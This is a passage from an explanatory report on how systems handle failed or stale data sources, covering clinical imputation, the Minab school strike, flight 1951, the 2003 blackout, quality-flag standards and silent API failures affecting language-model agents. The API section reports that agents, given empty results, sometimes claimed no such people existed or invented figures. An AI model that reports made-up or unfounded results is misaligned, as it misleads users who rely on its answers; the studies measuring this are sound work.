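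A small error can change a decision when a larger one does not. For an artificial patient, a 60-year-old smoker with high blood pressure, using the averages lowered the estimated risk from 11.2 to 8.2 percent, which is still above the threshold. For another, a 65-year-old non-smoker with a true risk of 4.3 percent, estimating the missing inputs from her age and body mass index gave 5.3 percent. This error was only a third as large, but it moved her above the threshold.

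The researchers got better results when they kept the uncertainty about the missing values. In their most sensitive method, software generated many plausible sets of values and calculated a woman's risk from each. When they flagged every woman for whom at least 5 percent of these risks were above the threshold, they found 25 of the 26, with 25 false alarms. With a cut-off of 30 percent, they found 16, with 9 false alarms. Mühlemann and colleagues favour a low cut-off because the follow-up is only a blood sample. As in the evacuation rule, the action is a small burden compared with the loss it could prevent.

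Some systems fill in missing values during treatment. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a model for nausea and vomiting after surgery that ran in the electronic patient record during anaesthesia. The physician could not supply missing information once the patient was unconscious, so the researchers built further models to estimate it, which they considered better than inserting an overall average. Such methods are hard to move into ordinary clinics. Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues point out in *Real-time handling of Missing Predictor Values when implementing and using prediction models* that many of them need immediate access to the data of similar patients.

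How much accuracy a model loses when missing inputs are imputed depends on the imputation method. *Comparison of the effects of imputation methods for missing data* reports the AUC of a cardiovascular model, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. The AUC was 0.804 with complete data, 0.777 with the best imputation method and 0.668 with the worst. However, *Choosing Clinical Variables for Risk Stratification Post-Acute Coronary Syndrome* found that a 19-input model could outperform GRACE, an established score for heart patients, without highly accurate imputation, which is a good reason to use the model when inputs are missing. But both results describe performance over a group, and an individual patient may still fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

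Nobody seems to have surveyed how often calculators in clinical use show the doctor which inputs the software filled in. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, on patients in hospital with COVID-19, proposes reporting a range of probabilities along with the average. A range shows the doctor that the result is uncertain, but not what to do about it. If the display also showed that the blood pressure was missing, she could take it within a minute. In the Bern data, adding the real blood pressure reduced the best method's average error score by about a quarter, from 0.346 to 0.257.

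### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the United States' war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

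By most accounts, the cause was an outdated entry in a targeting database. This is a limiting case of the problem because the primary source itself supplied the stale value, without any feed failing or software switching to a fallback. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance. The database still listed the site as military. Just Security, a publication on law and national security, notes that the Guard's navy used other buildings on the same block, which were lawful targets.

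Such an entry is right until the building's use changes and completely wrong afterwards, whereas the error in a river level grows steadily. The chance that the use has changed rises with time. If a share $h$ of sites changes use each year, that chance is about $1 - e^{-ht}$ after $t$ years. At an assumed 2 percent a year, it would be 18 percent after ten years. Given the harm a mistake would do, that would be far too high for a strike without checking the site again.

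The commanders may already have had what seems like the obvious remedy, a label showing the age of the entry. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July 2026, Cohen cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Aydogan (2026) relays the same reporting in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* and writes that the alerts called for people to verify old entries again before using them. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this account.

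If it is correct, the commanders lacked the news that the building had changed, rather than the age of the entry. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no connection to the targeting database. From an age warning, a commander could learn that the entry might be wrong, but not that someone had already seen signs that it was.

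The warnings may also have been too common to stand out. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones for later. That order makes sense for finding mobile targets, but it doesn't account for the harm from striking a fixed building that civilians have taken over.

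There are still no official findings to check these accounts against. The investigating officer submitted a report in April. In October, a Pentagon official told reporters that the investigation was ongoing, while unnamed sources said the department intended to hold the report until after the November elections. On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026) reported that officials had still not given the cause.

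AI's role in the Minab school strike is disputed. US planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. Officials familiar with the inquiry say some staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

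In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) argued in June that the data had failed, not the system, because a person consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion. CNN's later account weakens this argument, since that person might have seen the warnings and checked. But it does not show that Maven was at fault. That depends on which screens the planners and commanders worked from, whether the warnings appeared there, and whether people skipped checks because they thought the software had done them. The published accounts do not settle these points.

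### Reasons for disclosure besides accuracy

So far, the case for a notice has been that it leads to a better decision. Other arguments for disclosure could apply even if the recommended action stays the same.

One reason to disclose a fallback is that people's responsibility for a decision depends partly on whether they knew what it rested on. US targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike. If nobody told them that an entry was ten years old, much of the blame belongs to the people who maintained the database, as Santoro argues. If the commanders saw a warning and went ahead, they share the blame. People can still be responsible without knowing, however. The officers of the Royal Majesty did not know about the switch, but investigators faulted them because they could have found out by checking. A notice can also be unfair to the person who receives it if it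 shifts the blame to her without giving her the time or means to act differently. The anaesthetist whose software estimates a missing predictor is nearly in this position. The argument therefore supports disclosure to people who can still change course. When they can't, responsibility stays with those who designed or approved the fallback.

Another argument is that people often have information that the system lacks. At a fallback reading of 4.70 metres, the flood manager's best choice on the estimate alone is to evacuate, at a cost of 1. If she can send someone to read the painted scale on the bridge and get the true level in time, she needs to evacuate only in the 23 percent of cases where the river overtops the levee. Her expected cost falls to 0.23 plus the cost of the trip. Without a notice, she has no particular reason to send anyone.

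The argument fails where people depend on the same data as the system. Santoro gives the example of a hospital model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. He thinks the model missed cases because the electronic records were incomplete, and he writes that a clinician would have had the same poor records. That is true of someone reading the chart in an office, but a clinician at the bedside can examine the patient. In Minab, the independent information was in a separate tool, so a warning would have helped only if it had made someone look for it. Some targeting experts hope software will do part of this checking, for example by comparing military entries with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Even people with better information may not combine it well with the system's output, a question for the experiments on reliance.

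Faults often get repaired only if somebody notices them, and a good fallback makes them harder to notice because the screen keeps showing believable numbers. The flood town's gauge could lie in the river for weeks before anyone found out. But an automatic message to the engineers would solve that problem without involving the emergency manager, so this is a better argument for reporting faults to maintainers than for notifying decision-makers. It supports notifying her mainly when no engineer is watching, or when she is the one who can insist on a repair.

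People can also notice a problem without correcting it. After the analyst's remark in 2019, other staff reviewed the building in Minab several times, according to the Los Angeles Times, but none updated the targeting database. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote that the database had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon was already planning a replacement, but it is now years behind schedule, and the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine still treats the old database as the authoritative source.

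## How a system finds out that its source has failed

A system can report only the failures it detects. The Royal Majesty's receiver detected the loss of its antenna within seconds, but many systems keep using bad data because nothing in the data marks it as bad.

If a source signals that it has failed, software only has to read the status. Unsignalled failures are harder to detect. Suppose the flood town's gauge is lying in the mud and sends 1.80 metres every hour with an "ok" status. A healthy gauge could send the same message on a dry day, so no check on the message alone can tell the two apart. Software needs outside evidence, such as a clock, another instrument or a further query to the same source. The common checks differ mainly in what evidence they use, and each misses some kinds of failure.

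### Timeouts and age limits

With a *timeout*, the software treats a source as failed if nothing arrives within a set period, such as 75 minutes for a gauge that reports every hour. This catches a dead transmitter or a cut line. A shorter timeout detects failures sooner but causes more false alarms when messages are late. No timeout can detect the problem with the gauge in the mud, because its messages keep arriving on time.

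An *age limit* compares the current time with the time of the measurement. It catches a relay station that sends the noon reading again every hour, which a timeout would accept. Designers can work out the limit from the error that the decision can tolerate. If the quantity changes at a rate of at most $r_{\max}$ and the tolerable error is $e_{\max}$, the oldest acceptable reading has age

$$A_{\max} = \frac{e_{\max}}{r_{\max}}.$$

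If a river can rise 50 centimetres an hour and the tolerance is 10 centimetres, a reading can be out of date after 12 minutes. An hourly gauge can't meet that limit even when it works perfectly, so the designers would need one that reports more often.

An age limit works only if each timestamp records when the value was measured. If the software records when the value arrived instead, a noon measurement that arrives at midnight looks new. An age limit also doesn't detect the failure of a gauge stuck in mud, because the gauge still takes a new measurement every hour.

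### Range checks, second sources and flight 1951

A *range check* rejects values, such as a river level of 40 metres, that are outside fixed limits. It takes little computation and catches many typing and transmission errors, but a wrong value can easily fall inside the limits.

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed into a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. During the approach, the left one gave a height of −8 feet while the aircraft was still far above the ground.

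The altimeter's computer labelled this reading of −8 feet "normal", which meant that it had found no fault and that other systems could use the value. But a height of −8 feet cannot occur, because even on the runway the valid readings are between −2 and −6 feet. The designers had allowed a range that included −8 feet, and a lower limit of −6 feet would have excluded it.

Tighter limits would not have caught every false reading. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, cuts the engines to idle for touchdown when the height drops below 27 feet and certain other conditions hold. A false reading of 20 feet could have had the same effect as one of −8 feet, and no range check could reject 20 feet, because every aircraft passes through that height when it lands. A limit on how fast the height reading may change would be more likely to catch a sudden jump, though not a slow drift.

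The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left one reported a fault. The right altimeter was working, and the autopilot was using it to follow the correct path down to the runway. As the autothrottle cut the thrust, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on this path, and the aircraft slowed until it stalled. The harm came from the autothrottle's failure to switch to the accurate fallback source.

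In a human-factors study of the crash, Dekker (2023) writes that no cockpit flag, warning or light indicated the altimeter fault. The captain's display showed −8 feet, and the pilots knew the left altimeter was wrong, but neither their manuals nor their training explained that the autothrottle depended on it. They could still have noticed the falling speed on their displays, and the Dutch Safety Board counts their failure to monitor it among the causes.

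The altimeter's built-in self-test did not reveal the fault. The left computer passed it even after the crash, and investigators never found out what had caused the false height. Flight data from the same aircraft contained 148 erroneous heights in 1,143 flights over ten months, and pilots had reported only a few of them. Boeing estimated that in 2008 one of the two altimeters gave a wrong height without a failure warning 456 times, and that there were 2,075 cases with an error message or a dead altimeter. On these figures, about 18 percent of the failures came without a warning.

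An unsignalled failure can also leave people without a procedure to follow. Boeing's pre-departure manual said that crews must not use the autothrottle for an approach if the associated altimeter was out of order. The Board asked whether this rule should also apply in flight. Boeing declined, partly on the grounds that an emergency checklist has to start from a failure identified by an alert or warning, and this failure had produced neither.

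A *comparison with a second source* could have caught the error. From 2006, new 737s had autothrottle software that allowed the landing mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had another manufacturer's autothrottle and could not run this software. In tests after the accident, the newer software did not always prevent the autothrottle from wrongly entering landing mode.

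Comparing two sources shows whether they disagree, but not which one is wrong. That was enough for the autothrottle, which could respond to a disagreement by not cutting the thrust. A system that has to choose a value needs a third source or information about how each source tends to fail. The sources must also be independent, unlike the two positions that the Royal Majesty's autopilot compared.

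Setting the tolerance means balancing false alarms against missed faults. If two river gauges each have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{2} \approx 14$ centimetres. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 42 centimetres, would go off by chance about once in 370 comparisons, which is once every 15 days with hourly readings. But if one gauge starts to read 30 centimetres too low, a single comparison will usually not detect the error, and the gauge could read 4.70 metres when the river is already at the top of the levee, at 5.00 metres.

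### Heartbeats and the 2003 blackout

Some sources send data only when something happens. A timeout is useless for these, because a quiet alarm system and a failed one both send nothing. Designers therefore add a *heartbeat*, a signal sent at regular intervals to show that the source is still running.

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had no such signal for its alarm software on 14 August 2003. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the blackout that followed, the software got stuck while processing an alarm shortly after 14:14, and no further alarms reached the control room. The rest of the system kept collecting valid grid data, so the operators could have monitored the grid by checking the screens one by one, but they had no reason to.

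Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines shut down after touching overgrown trees. FirstEnergy's operators received no alarm for any of them and began to recognize their situation only at about 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. Their alarm system had no alarm for its own failure, though such systems can include one.

Other checks worked, but they alerted the IT staff and not the people running the grid. When the server that hosted the alarm software failed at 14:41, a backup took over automatically. The alarm program was still stuck when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the IT staff, who began working on the servers without telling the control room.

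They restarted the main server at 15:08. The startup diagnostics showed that all the expected processes were running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were coming in again.

A simple heartbeat might have missed this too, because one part of a program can keep sending "still running" while another part is stuck. A better check is to send a harmless test event through the whole system every few minutes and confirm that an alarm appears on the operators' screens, since this tests the function people depend on as well as the process behind it.

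While both servers were down, paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement. The inquiry found no sign that any operator noticed. An age limit on the measurements would have exposed the problem, which a check that the printers were working would have missed.

The operators also had a second source of information, the telephone. At 14:32, the neighbouring power company AEP called about a line that had briefly disconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm or log entry for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. The report was independent and correct, but it didn't expose the failure because the operator judged it against the broken alarm system. When two sources disagree, the one people normally trust needs testing as much as the unfamiliar one.

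### Services that answer a different question

Agents often get their data through an *API*, an interface that lets software send requests to a service. A request contains *parameters*, such as a job title or a company size. If a service can't interpret a parameter, it may ignore it or find no matches and still report success, as the people-search service did with "vice_president". Timeouts, age limits and heartbeats don't catch this error because the service still appears to be working normally.

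One defence is to reject a bad request before the service answers it. Software can do this only if the rules are machine-readable, for example as a list of permitted values. Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions for their SilentProbe study. Only 15.2 percent of the parameters had any rule that software could check, and 7.5 percent had a list of permitted values. In 40.1 percent of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in prose. Only 0.3 percent of parameters had a list of values that appeared only in prose.

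The researchers then sent altered requests to live services from 27 vendors. For each parameter, they compared three queries: one without the parameter, one with a valid value, and one with the value altered as a language model might alter it, such as "uk" for "gb". If the altered query returned the same results as the query without the parameter, the service had ignored the altered value. If the altered query returned nothing while the valid one returned records, the service had not recognized the altered value. A single response would not reveal either failure.

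The services correctly interpreted 47 of the 219 altered requests that were scored. Among the rest, the form of the rule made a large difference to whether the failure was reported. All 111 requests that broke a machine-checkable rule produced an explicit error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently.

All four authors list the company Monid as an affiliation and declare it as a competing interest, since they reached the vendors through Monid's service. Monid's software raised 110 of the 111 honest errors before the requests reached any vendor. This shows that a validator works if it has rules to enforce, but it is weak evidence of how the vendors would have treated those requests. The silent failures are better evidence about vendors, because those requests had passed Monid's validator. The sample covers only cheap, read-only services available through Monid,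 so 44 of 61 is not an estimate for APIs in general.

The paper's totals also don't quite match the breakdown by vendor in its appendix, which adds up to 254 tests and 64 silent failures. The paper does not explain the difference. On the appendix's figures, 64 of 82 requests under prose-only rules failed silently, and still none did under machine-checkable rules, so the conclusion would be the same.

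In another experiment, twelve language models used these services for ordinary tasks, such as counting the engineers at US companies. The description of one parameter listed only one of its eighteen accepted terms, "executive", as an example. The models never found a valid term in 88 attempts. After the researchers added the full list to the machine-readable description, none of 89 attempts failed. This suggests that the interface caused the failures and that a better model would have had the same trouble guessing.

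The researchers also let the models see the results and answer the user. In 94 of these runs, the model ended up with a success status but no records. The models detected the failure in 12 percent of the runs and never repaired it. In 41 percent they said that no such people existed, and in 12 percent they invented a figure.

Li and colleagues counted a failure as detected only if the model tried a different value before answering. Most of the answers included some hedging, so the models may have suspected a problem more often than 12 percent of the time. The retries failed because the models tried synonyms. The accepted term for information security staff, for example, was "it", which a model would not find by trying "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec". The percentages cover only cases where a silent failure had occurred, so they don't measure how common such failures are. In 384 attempts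 with two other vendors' services, the models never got an empty result of this kind.

An easy way to check an empty result is to send the query again without the filter. If records now appear, the service may not have recognized the filter value. The system must not report the unfiltered count as the answer, however. One model dropped its filter and got 42,619,384 records that had nothing to do with the question.

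This kind of comparison cannot detect some errors. The description of a car-search service listed the possible conditions as "used or new", although the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts. The service answered that request correctly. Finding the error requires knowing what the user wanted, which neither the request nor the response contains.

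### A rule for checking counts

A *consistency rule* checks whether several values could all be correct together. If the river upstream has risen by a metre in six hours and the town's gauge has not moved, something is probably wrong. Rules like this have exceptions, but a rule about counts can be exact.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, built a system called SilentGuard around such a rule. The researchers work at Virginia Tech and the biotechnology company Genentech. SilentGuard runs in the *harness*, the ordinary software that carries out an agent's tool calls. Suppose that an agent asks a catalogue how many tumour samples passed quality control. Let $A$ be the condition that a sample comes from a tumour and $B$ the condition that it passed. The tumour samples that passed and those that did not must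 add up to all the tumour samples:

$$N(A \land B) + N(A \land \lnot B) = N(A).$$

If 90 of 150 tumour samples passed the quality filter, a working service returns 90 for the first query, 60 for the second and 150 for the third. A service that ignores the filter returns 150 each time, so the first two counts don't add up to the third. The harness sends the extra queries itself and repeats the test for each condition, so a question with three conditions takes six extra queries.

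The rule misses any fault that affects all the queries in the same way. If the service treats a value as a match whenever it begins with the right letters, it will wrongly add some samples to the first count and omit them from the second, and the sum will still be correct. The rule can also reject correct counts, because samples with no recorded result may belong to neither group, and the total in a live database can change between queries.

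Dip and colleagues tested how often real services ignore filters by sending requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success status. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. Some services also cut long lists short without reporting an error or ignored a filter with a typing error in its value. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

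The researchers then gave seven language models counting tasks on nine of the services, with one filter name slightly wrong in the documentation. The models reported a wrong count 89.8 percent of the time without protection and 21.3 percent with SilentGuard. Correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 percent.

This improvement came from a simpler check, not from the counting rule. The check compares each parameter name with the service's published list and rejects unknown names before the request goes out. On its own, it left 21.0 percent of answers wrong. On several services, the rejection includes the list of allowed names, which helps the agent recover. Most of the remaining errors occurred on services where the filter is part of a longer search text, so there is no separate name to check. The 89.8 percent is not a rate for normal use, because the researchers had planted a mistake in every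 task. With correct documentation, the unprotected models answered 92.1 percent of the tasks correctly.

Checking a filter's name against a list does not catch a wrong value. In a further test, the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the wrong date format. The service ignored dates in that format, and with the name check alone every answer was wrong. To catch such errors, SilentGuard can also change the filter's value and check whether the count changes. With this check, 20.0 percent of answers were wrong and 77.1 percent gave no count. Four of the seven wrong answers passed the check because the live total had changed slightly between the two queries.

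### Withholding, warning and repairing

When a result fails a check, SilentGuard sends the same query once more and accepts the new result if it passes. After a second failure, its response depends on how likely the check is to be mistaken. Besides exact rules, it can use rules that software has learned from earlier correct responses, for example that a certain field is always positive. If such a rule has held on $n$ correct examples, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as

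$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

SilentGuard sets the estimated error rate for exact rules to zero. If a rule's rate is at most 1 percent, SilentGuard removes the failed value from what the agent sees. Otherwise, it leaves the value in place and adds a warning. A learned rule would need at least 98 correct examples to justify withholding a value, and none in the study had that many, so SilentGuard withheld results that failed an exact check and warned about results that failed a learned one.

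The counting rule got its main test on a benchmark that the researchers built themselves, with planted faults that persist however often the agent asks. They compared several ways of acting on a failed check:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers under faults, average of seven models | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
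| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the value | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

A correct warning alone barely helped. Allowing models to give no number helped some of them a lot and others hardly at all. Withholding worked for all of them because it did not depend on how they responded to the warning.

Newer models may handle warnings better, but the evidence is mixed. A warning cut wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in faulty runs from 89.4 to 11.3 percent, but it also lowered the model's correct answers when nothing was wrong from 98.6 to 77.8 percent. Two other GPT-5.6 models still gave wrong counts in more than half of the faulty runs. The tests ran on Genentech's internal platform, and company policy prevents the researchers from releasing the logs.

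Withholding rarely produces the right answer. Under faults, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent, and nearly all the other answers gave no count. In effect, SilentGuard turns an unsignalled failure into an ordinary outage. For the emergency manager, that would be an improvement, since a blank screen gives her a reason to send someone to the bridge and a false reading of 1.80 metres does not. But withholding is a disadvantage when someone could still have used the number with a warning. The low error rate also applies only to faults that the rule can detect. On six new kinds of fault, which the researchers wrote after finishing the system, wrong answers fell only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent.

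Repeating a call can be enough when a fault clears up quickly. On ToolMaze, another group's benchmark, agents completed 60.4 percent of tasks with one-time faults when the harness sent every call twice and used the second response, compared with 47.6 percent with SilentGuard. But repeating a call that takes an action is risky, because the second call may book another ticket or make another payment.

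The researchers also tried automatic repair, in which the harness recalculates a rejected count by another route and uses the result as a fallback. On the new kinds of fault, repair increased the number of correct counts returned from 41, when the harness withheld failed values, to 79, but it also increased the number of wrong counts from 53 to 102. The harness marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so a user could not have told them apart from the correct ones.

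## How the record of a switch reaches the screen or gets lost

Once a check detects a failure, software has to send that fact to the screen with the value. It usually does this with a quality flag, and several industries have standard codes for these flags. The codes differ in what they can express, and any program between the check and the screen can drop or misread them.

### What the standard codes can express

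The ship-data standard NMEA 0183 had no code for dead reckoning when the Royal Majesty ran aground, but it has one now. A position message includes a *mode indicator*, a letter that shows how the receiver got the position. ManualsLib's *GLL*, a page from an equipment manual, lists A for an ordinary satellite position, D for one with corrections, E for dead reckoning, M for manual input, S for a simulator and N for no valid data. A separate status field must be V, for invalid, in every mode except A and D, according to both that page and Trimble's *NMEA-0183 message*. Versions of the standard before 2.3 lack the mode indicator, according to the documentation for GPSD, a program that reads data from navigation receivers. The receiving device still has to check both fields. One marine device from JRC checks the status, then the mode indicator, and switches to another message type if either shows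 a problem.

IEC 61850, one of several standards used in power grids, covers data inside substations and gives each value a *validity* of good, questionable or invalid. IEC (2020), the text from the International Electrotechnical Commission, also defines detail flags such as "oldData", for a value that has not been updated within a set time, and a *source* field that reads either "process" or "substituted". A program must not use an invalid value but may use a questionable one.

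IEC 60870-5-104, a protocol that carries data from substations to control centres, has a single bit for each data-quality condition. WinCC OA's *Quality identification*, a manual page for control-room software, lists IV for invalid, NT for "not topical" (not updated in time) and SB for substituted. SB covers both values from a dispatcher and values that software inserted automatically, so the bit can't distinguish a reading phoned in from the substation from a program's estimate.

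Industrial equipment often uses OPC UA, which sorts its status codes into Good, Uncertain and Bad. OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* defines Uncertain_SubstituteValue as a value that someone overwrote by hand. Good_LocalOverride also typically means that someone disconnected the input and entered a value. A program that checks only the main category would treat the first hand-entered value as uncertain and the second as good.

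If communication fails and the server repeats the last good value, it returns the code Uncertain_NoCommunicationLastUsable. The server's timestamp then shows when it last checked the connection, and the time the value was last known to be true is no longer available. An age limit based on the server's timestamp could accept a value that is hours old.

Aircraft systems that use the ARINC 429 standard send two status bits with each value. For binary numbers, the four combinations mean failure warning, no computed data, functional test and normal operation. For some other data types, the same bits give a sign or direction (Curtiss-Wright, *TEC NOT 006 ARINC 429*, 2023). For example, 00 means "failure warning" on a binary number but "plus" or "north" on a decimal-coded one, so a receiver has to know the data type before it can read the status.

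FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, has a field called dataAbsentReason, with codes for why a value is missing, such as that nobody performed the test or the patient declined to answer. An observation may contain this field only if the observation has no value. Software that fills in an estimated blood pressure must therefore delete the reason the measurement was missing.

| Standard | Invalid | Old | Estimated | Replaced by hand |
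|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMEA 0183 | Status V, mode N | No code | Mode E | Mode M |
| IEC 61850 | "invalid" | "oldData" | No separate code | "substituted" |
| IEC 60870-5-104 | IV | NT | No separate code | SB |
| OPC UA | Bad | Uncertain_NoCommunicationLastUsable | No separate code | Uncertain_SubstituteValue or Good_LocalOverride |
| ARINC 429, binary numbers | Failure warning, no computed data | No code | No code | No code |
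| FHIR, dataAbsentReason | A reason instead of a value | No code | No code | No code |

None of these codes gives the likely size of the error, which the emergency manager needs in order to decide whether 4.70 metres is safe.

### Following one flagged value

Suppose the flood town's gauge fails at 02:10. The controller at the station estimates the level at 3.60 metres, sets the SB bit and sends the value on, so the record is correct at this point.

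The value can first lose its mark when software converts it from one standard to another. IEC's *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2013) compares the codes of five standards and warns that "loss of quality information can likely happen" in such conversions. TASE.2, which links control centres, distinguishes entered, calculated and estimated values, but IEC 60870-5-104 has only the substituted bit (SB) for all three. Local settings can also remove the mark. WinCC OA carries over the invalid bit (IV) automatically, but an engineer has to add a line to a configuration file for SB, or the 3.60 arrives without its mark.

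Other products keep the mark in a form that is easy to miss. When an otherwise good value has the SB (substituted) bit set, an Elipse driver reports its quality as "Good" with the sub-status "local override". A gateway described in ManualsLib's *IEC 61850 Ed.1 Client PIXIT* sends translated flags to the control station and shows the original flags only on a debug screen.

A data model meant to copy another standard's flags can still leave some out. Berry reported in *Quality61850 Class does not match the definition of Quality in IEC 61850-7-2* that a shared data model for control centres lacked two flags, "inconsistent" and "inaccurate". The working group added both, but its release note appears to swap the definitions of two others. "Suspect" now describes a value that estimation software has replaced, and "estimatorReplaced" describes one that disagrees with other values. Programmers who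 follow the names would therefore use these two flags in the opposite way from those who follow the definitions.

The flag can also disappear when software stores only the number, for example in a table with columns for time and level but none for quality. The next program then has to fill in a default, usually a favourable one. Cognite's *Status codes*, from an industrial data platform, treats a missing code as Good. Under IEC 61850, a device that doesn't support the source field uses the default, "process", so its replaced values look like measurements. "Unknown" would be a safer default because it would distinguish a lost flag from a favourable one.

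A *default for missing values* loses the record in a different way. Cognite's service returns only points with a Good status unless a program requests others. If the 3.60 has kept its flag, the service leaves it out and the program gets a gap. The program may then fill the gap with an average of 2.10 metres, which has no flag because the program never received the flagged value, so the record of both substitutions is lost.

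Averaging combines flagged and unflagged readings into one number, which needs its own status. Under OPC Foundation's *5.4.3.2 StatusCode calculation*, an OPC UA average is Good if the share of good readings reaches a threshold that the user can set. By default, uncertain readings count as bad, according to OPC Foundation's *4.2.1 General*, and an average is Bad only if all its readings are bad.

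Suppose a river rises one centimetre a minute and its level is read 60 times in an hour. The connection fails after 45 minutes, and the server repeats the last value 15 times with an Uncertain status. With the threshold at 70 percent, the hourly average is marked Good because 75 percent of the readings are Good. The standard's plain average also leaves out readings that are not Good, as an expert explains in the OPC Foundation forum thread *OPC UA Aggregates-Treat Uncertain As Bad* (2016), so it covers only the first 45 minutes and is about 7.5 centimetres too low. Including the held values would have reduced the error to about 2 centimetres, so discarding flagged data is not always the cautious choice.

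### The warning that web software ignored

A *cache* keeps copies of responses so that programs don't have to fetch them again. If the source is down, the cache may serve an expired copy and so act as a fallback source.

HTTP, the protocol of the web, once had a "Warning" header that could mark stale cached copies. According to the old standards quoted in SuikaWiki's *warn code*, the header carried information about a response that its status code might not reflect, typically about problems caused by caching. Code 110 meant that the response was stale, and 111 meant that the cache had tried to refresh it and failed. A page could arrive with the ordinary success status, 200, and still carry a warning.

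The current standard, Fielding's *HTTP Caching* (2022), made the Warning header obsolete. According to Requestly's *Warning*, a reference page that cites the standard, the reason was that software did not widely generate the header or show it to users. In a GitHub discussion (2019), a developer asked why the specification for how browsers fetch pages left the header out. Mark Nottingham, one of the caching standard's editors, agreed that nobody had implemented it in practice, and added that an earlier revision had already reduced it from a requirement to a recommendation. API Evangelist's *Warning*, an entry in a reference guide to web headers, also reports not finding the header in the guide's catalogue of APIs.

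Part of the information survives in the "Age" header, which gives the number of seconds since the source produced or confirmed the response. Nottingham's remark that it would help "if browser caches generated Age correctly" suggests that the header was unreliable in 2019. Age also doesn't show why a response is old. A forecast page that is three hours old because the cache could not reach the server looks the same as one that the site meant to keep for three hours.

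A program could ignore the Warning header and still work, so developers had little reason to read it, and because nobody read it, there was little reason for servers to send it. OPC UA partly avoids this problem. OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode* requires every program to check the status before using a result, but a careless programmer can skip that check. The stronger protection is that a server must send an empty value if the status is Bad, so a program that ignores the status has no plausible number to use by mistake. Uncertain values, including a last usable value, still arrive in full, so protection against misusing them depends on the programmer including the check.

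### Through the model and into a summary

Even if the 3.60 metres reaches the forecasting model with its flag intact, the model may have no input for the flag. A model that does have one, such as the river model from Nearing and colleagues, still outputs a number without a flag. So the surrounding software has to keep the flag and attach it to the result.

A summary written by a language model can omit the mark showing that a reading was substituted, even when the model received it. Suppose the input is "3.60 m, substituted, gauge lost 02:10" and the summary reads "The river is at 3.6 metres, below the evacuation level." The summary would pass a check for wrong figures because its number matches the input. It is safer to have ordinary software add the line about the gauge after the model has written its text.

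### Which flags an output should carry

A forecast with dozens of inputs cannot repeat all their flags in one line on a screen. Existing guidance for power grids mostly drops these flags. Under IEC's *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* (2021), the validity of an output follows that of the input, but the detail flags and the source do not carry over unless an engineer configures them to. A function can mark its output "good" when its input is rated worse if it has rules for reaching a safe result.

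The justification for not marking the output "substituted" is that nobody replaced it. This describes the output correctly, but the operator loses information she may need. A second code would solve the problem. The 2013 comparison lists one, "source inherited substituted", in an older data-access standard called DAIS. None of the other four standards has an equivalent.

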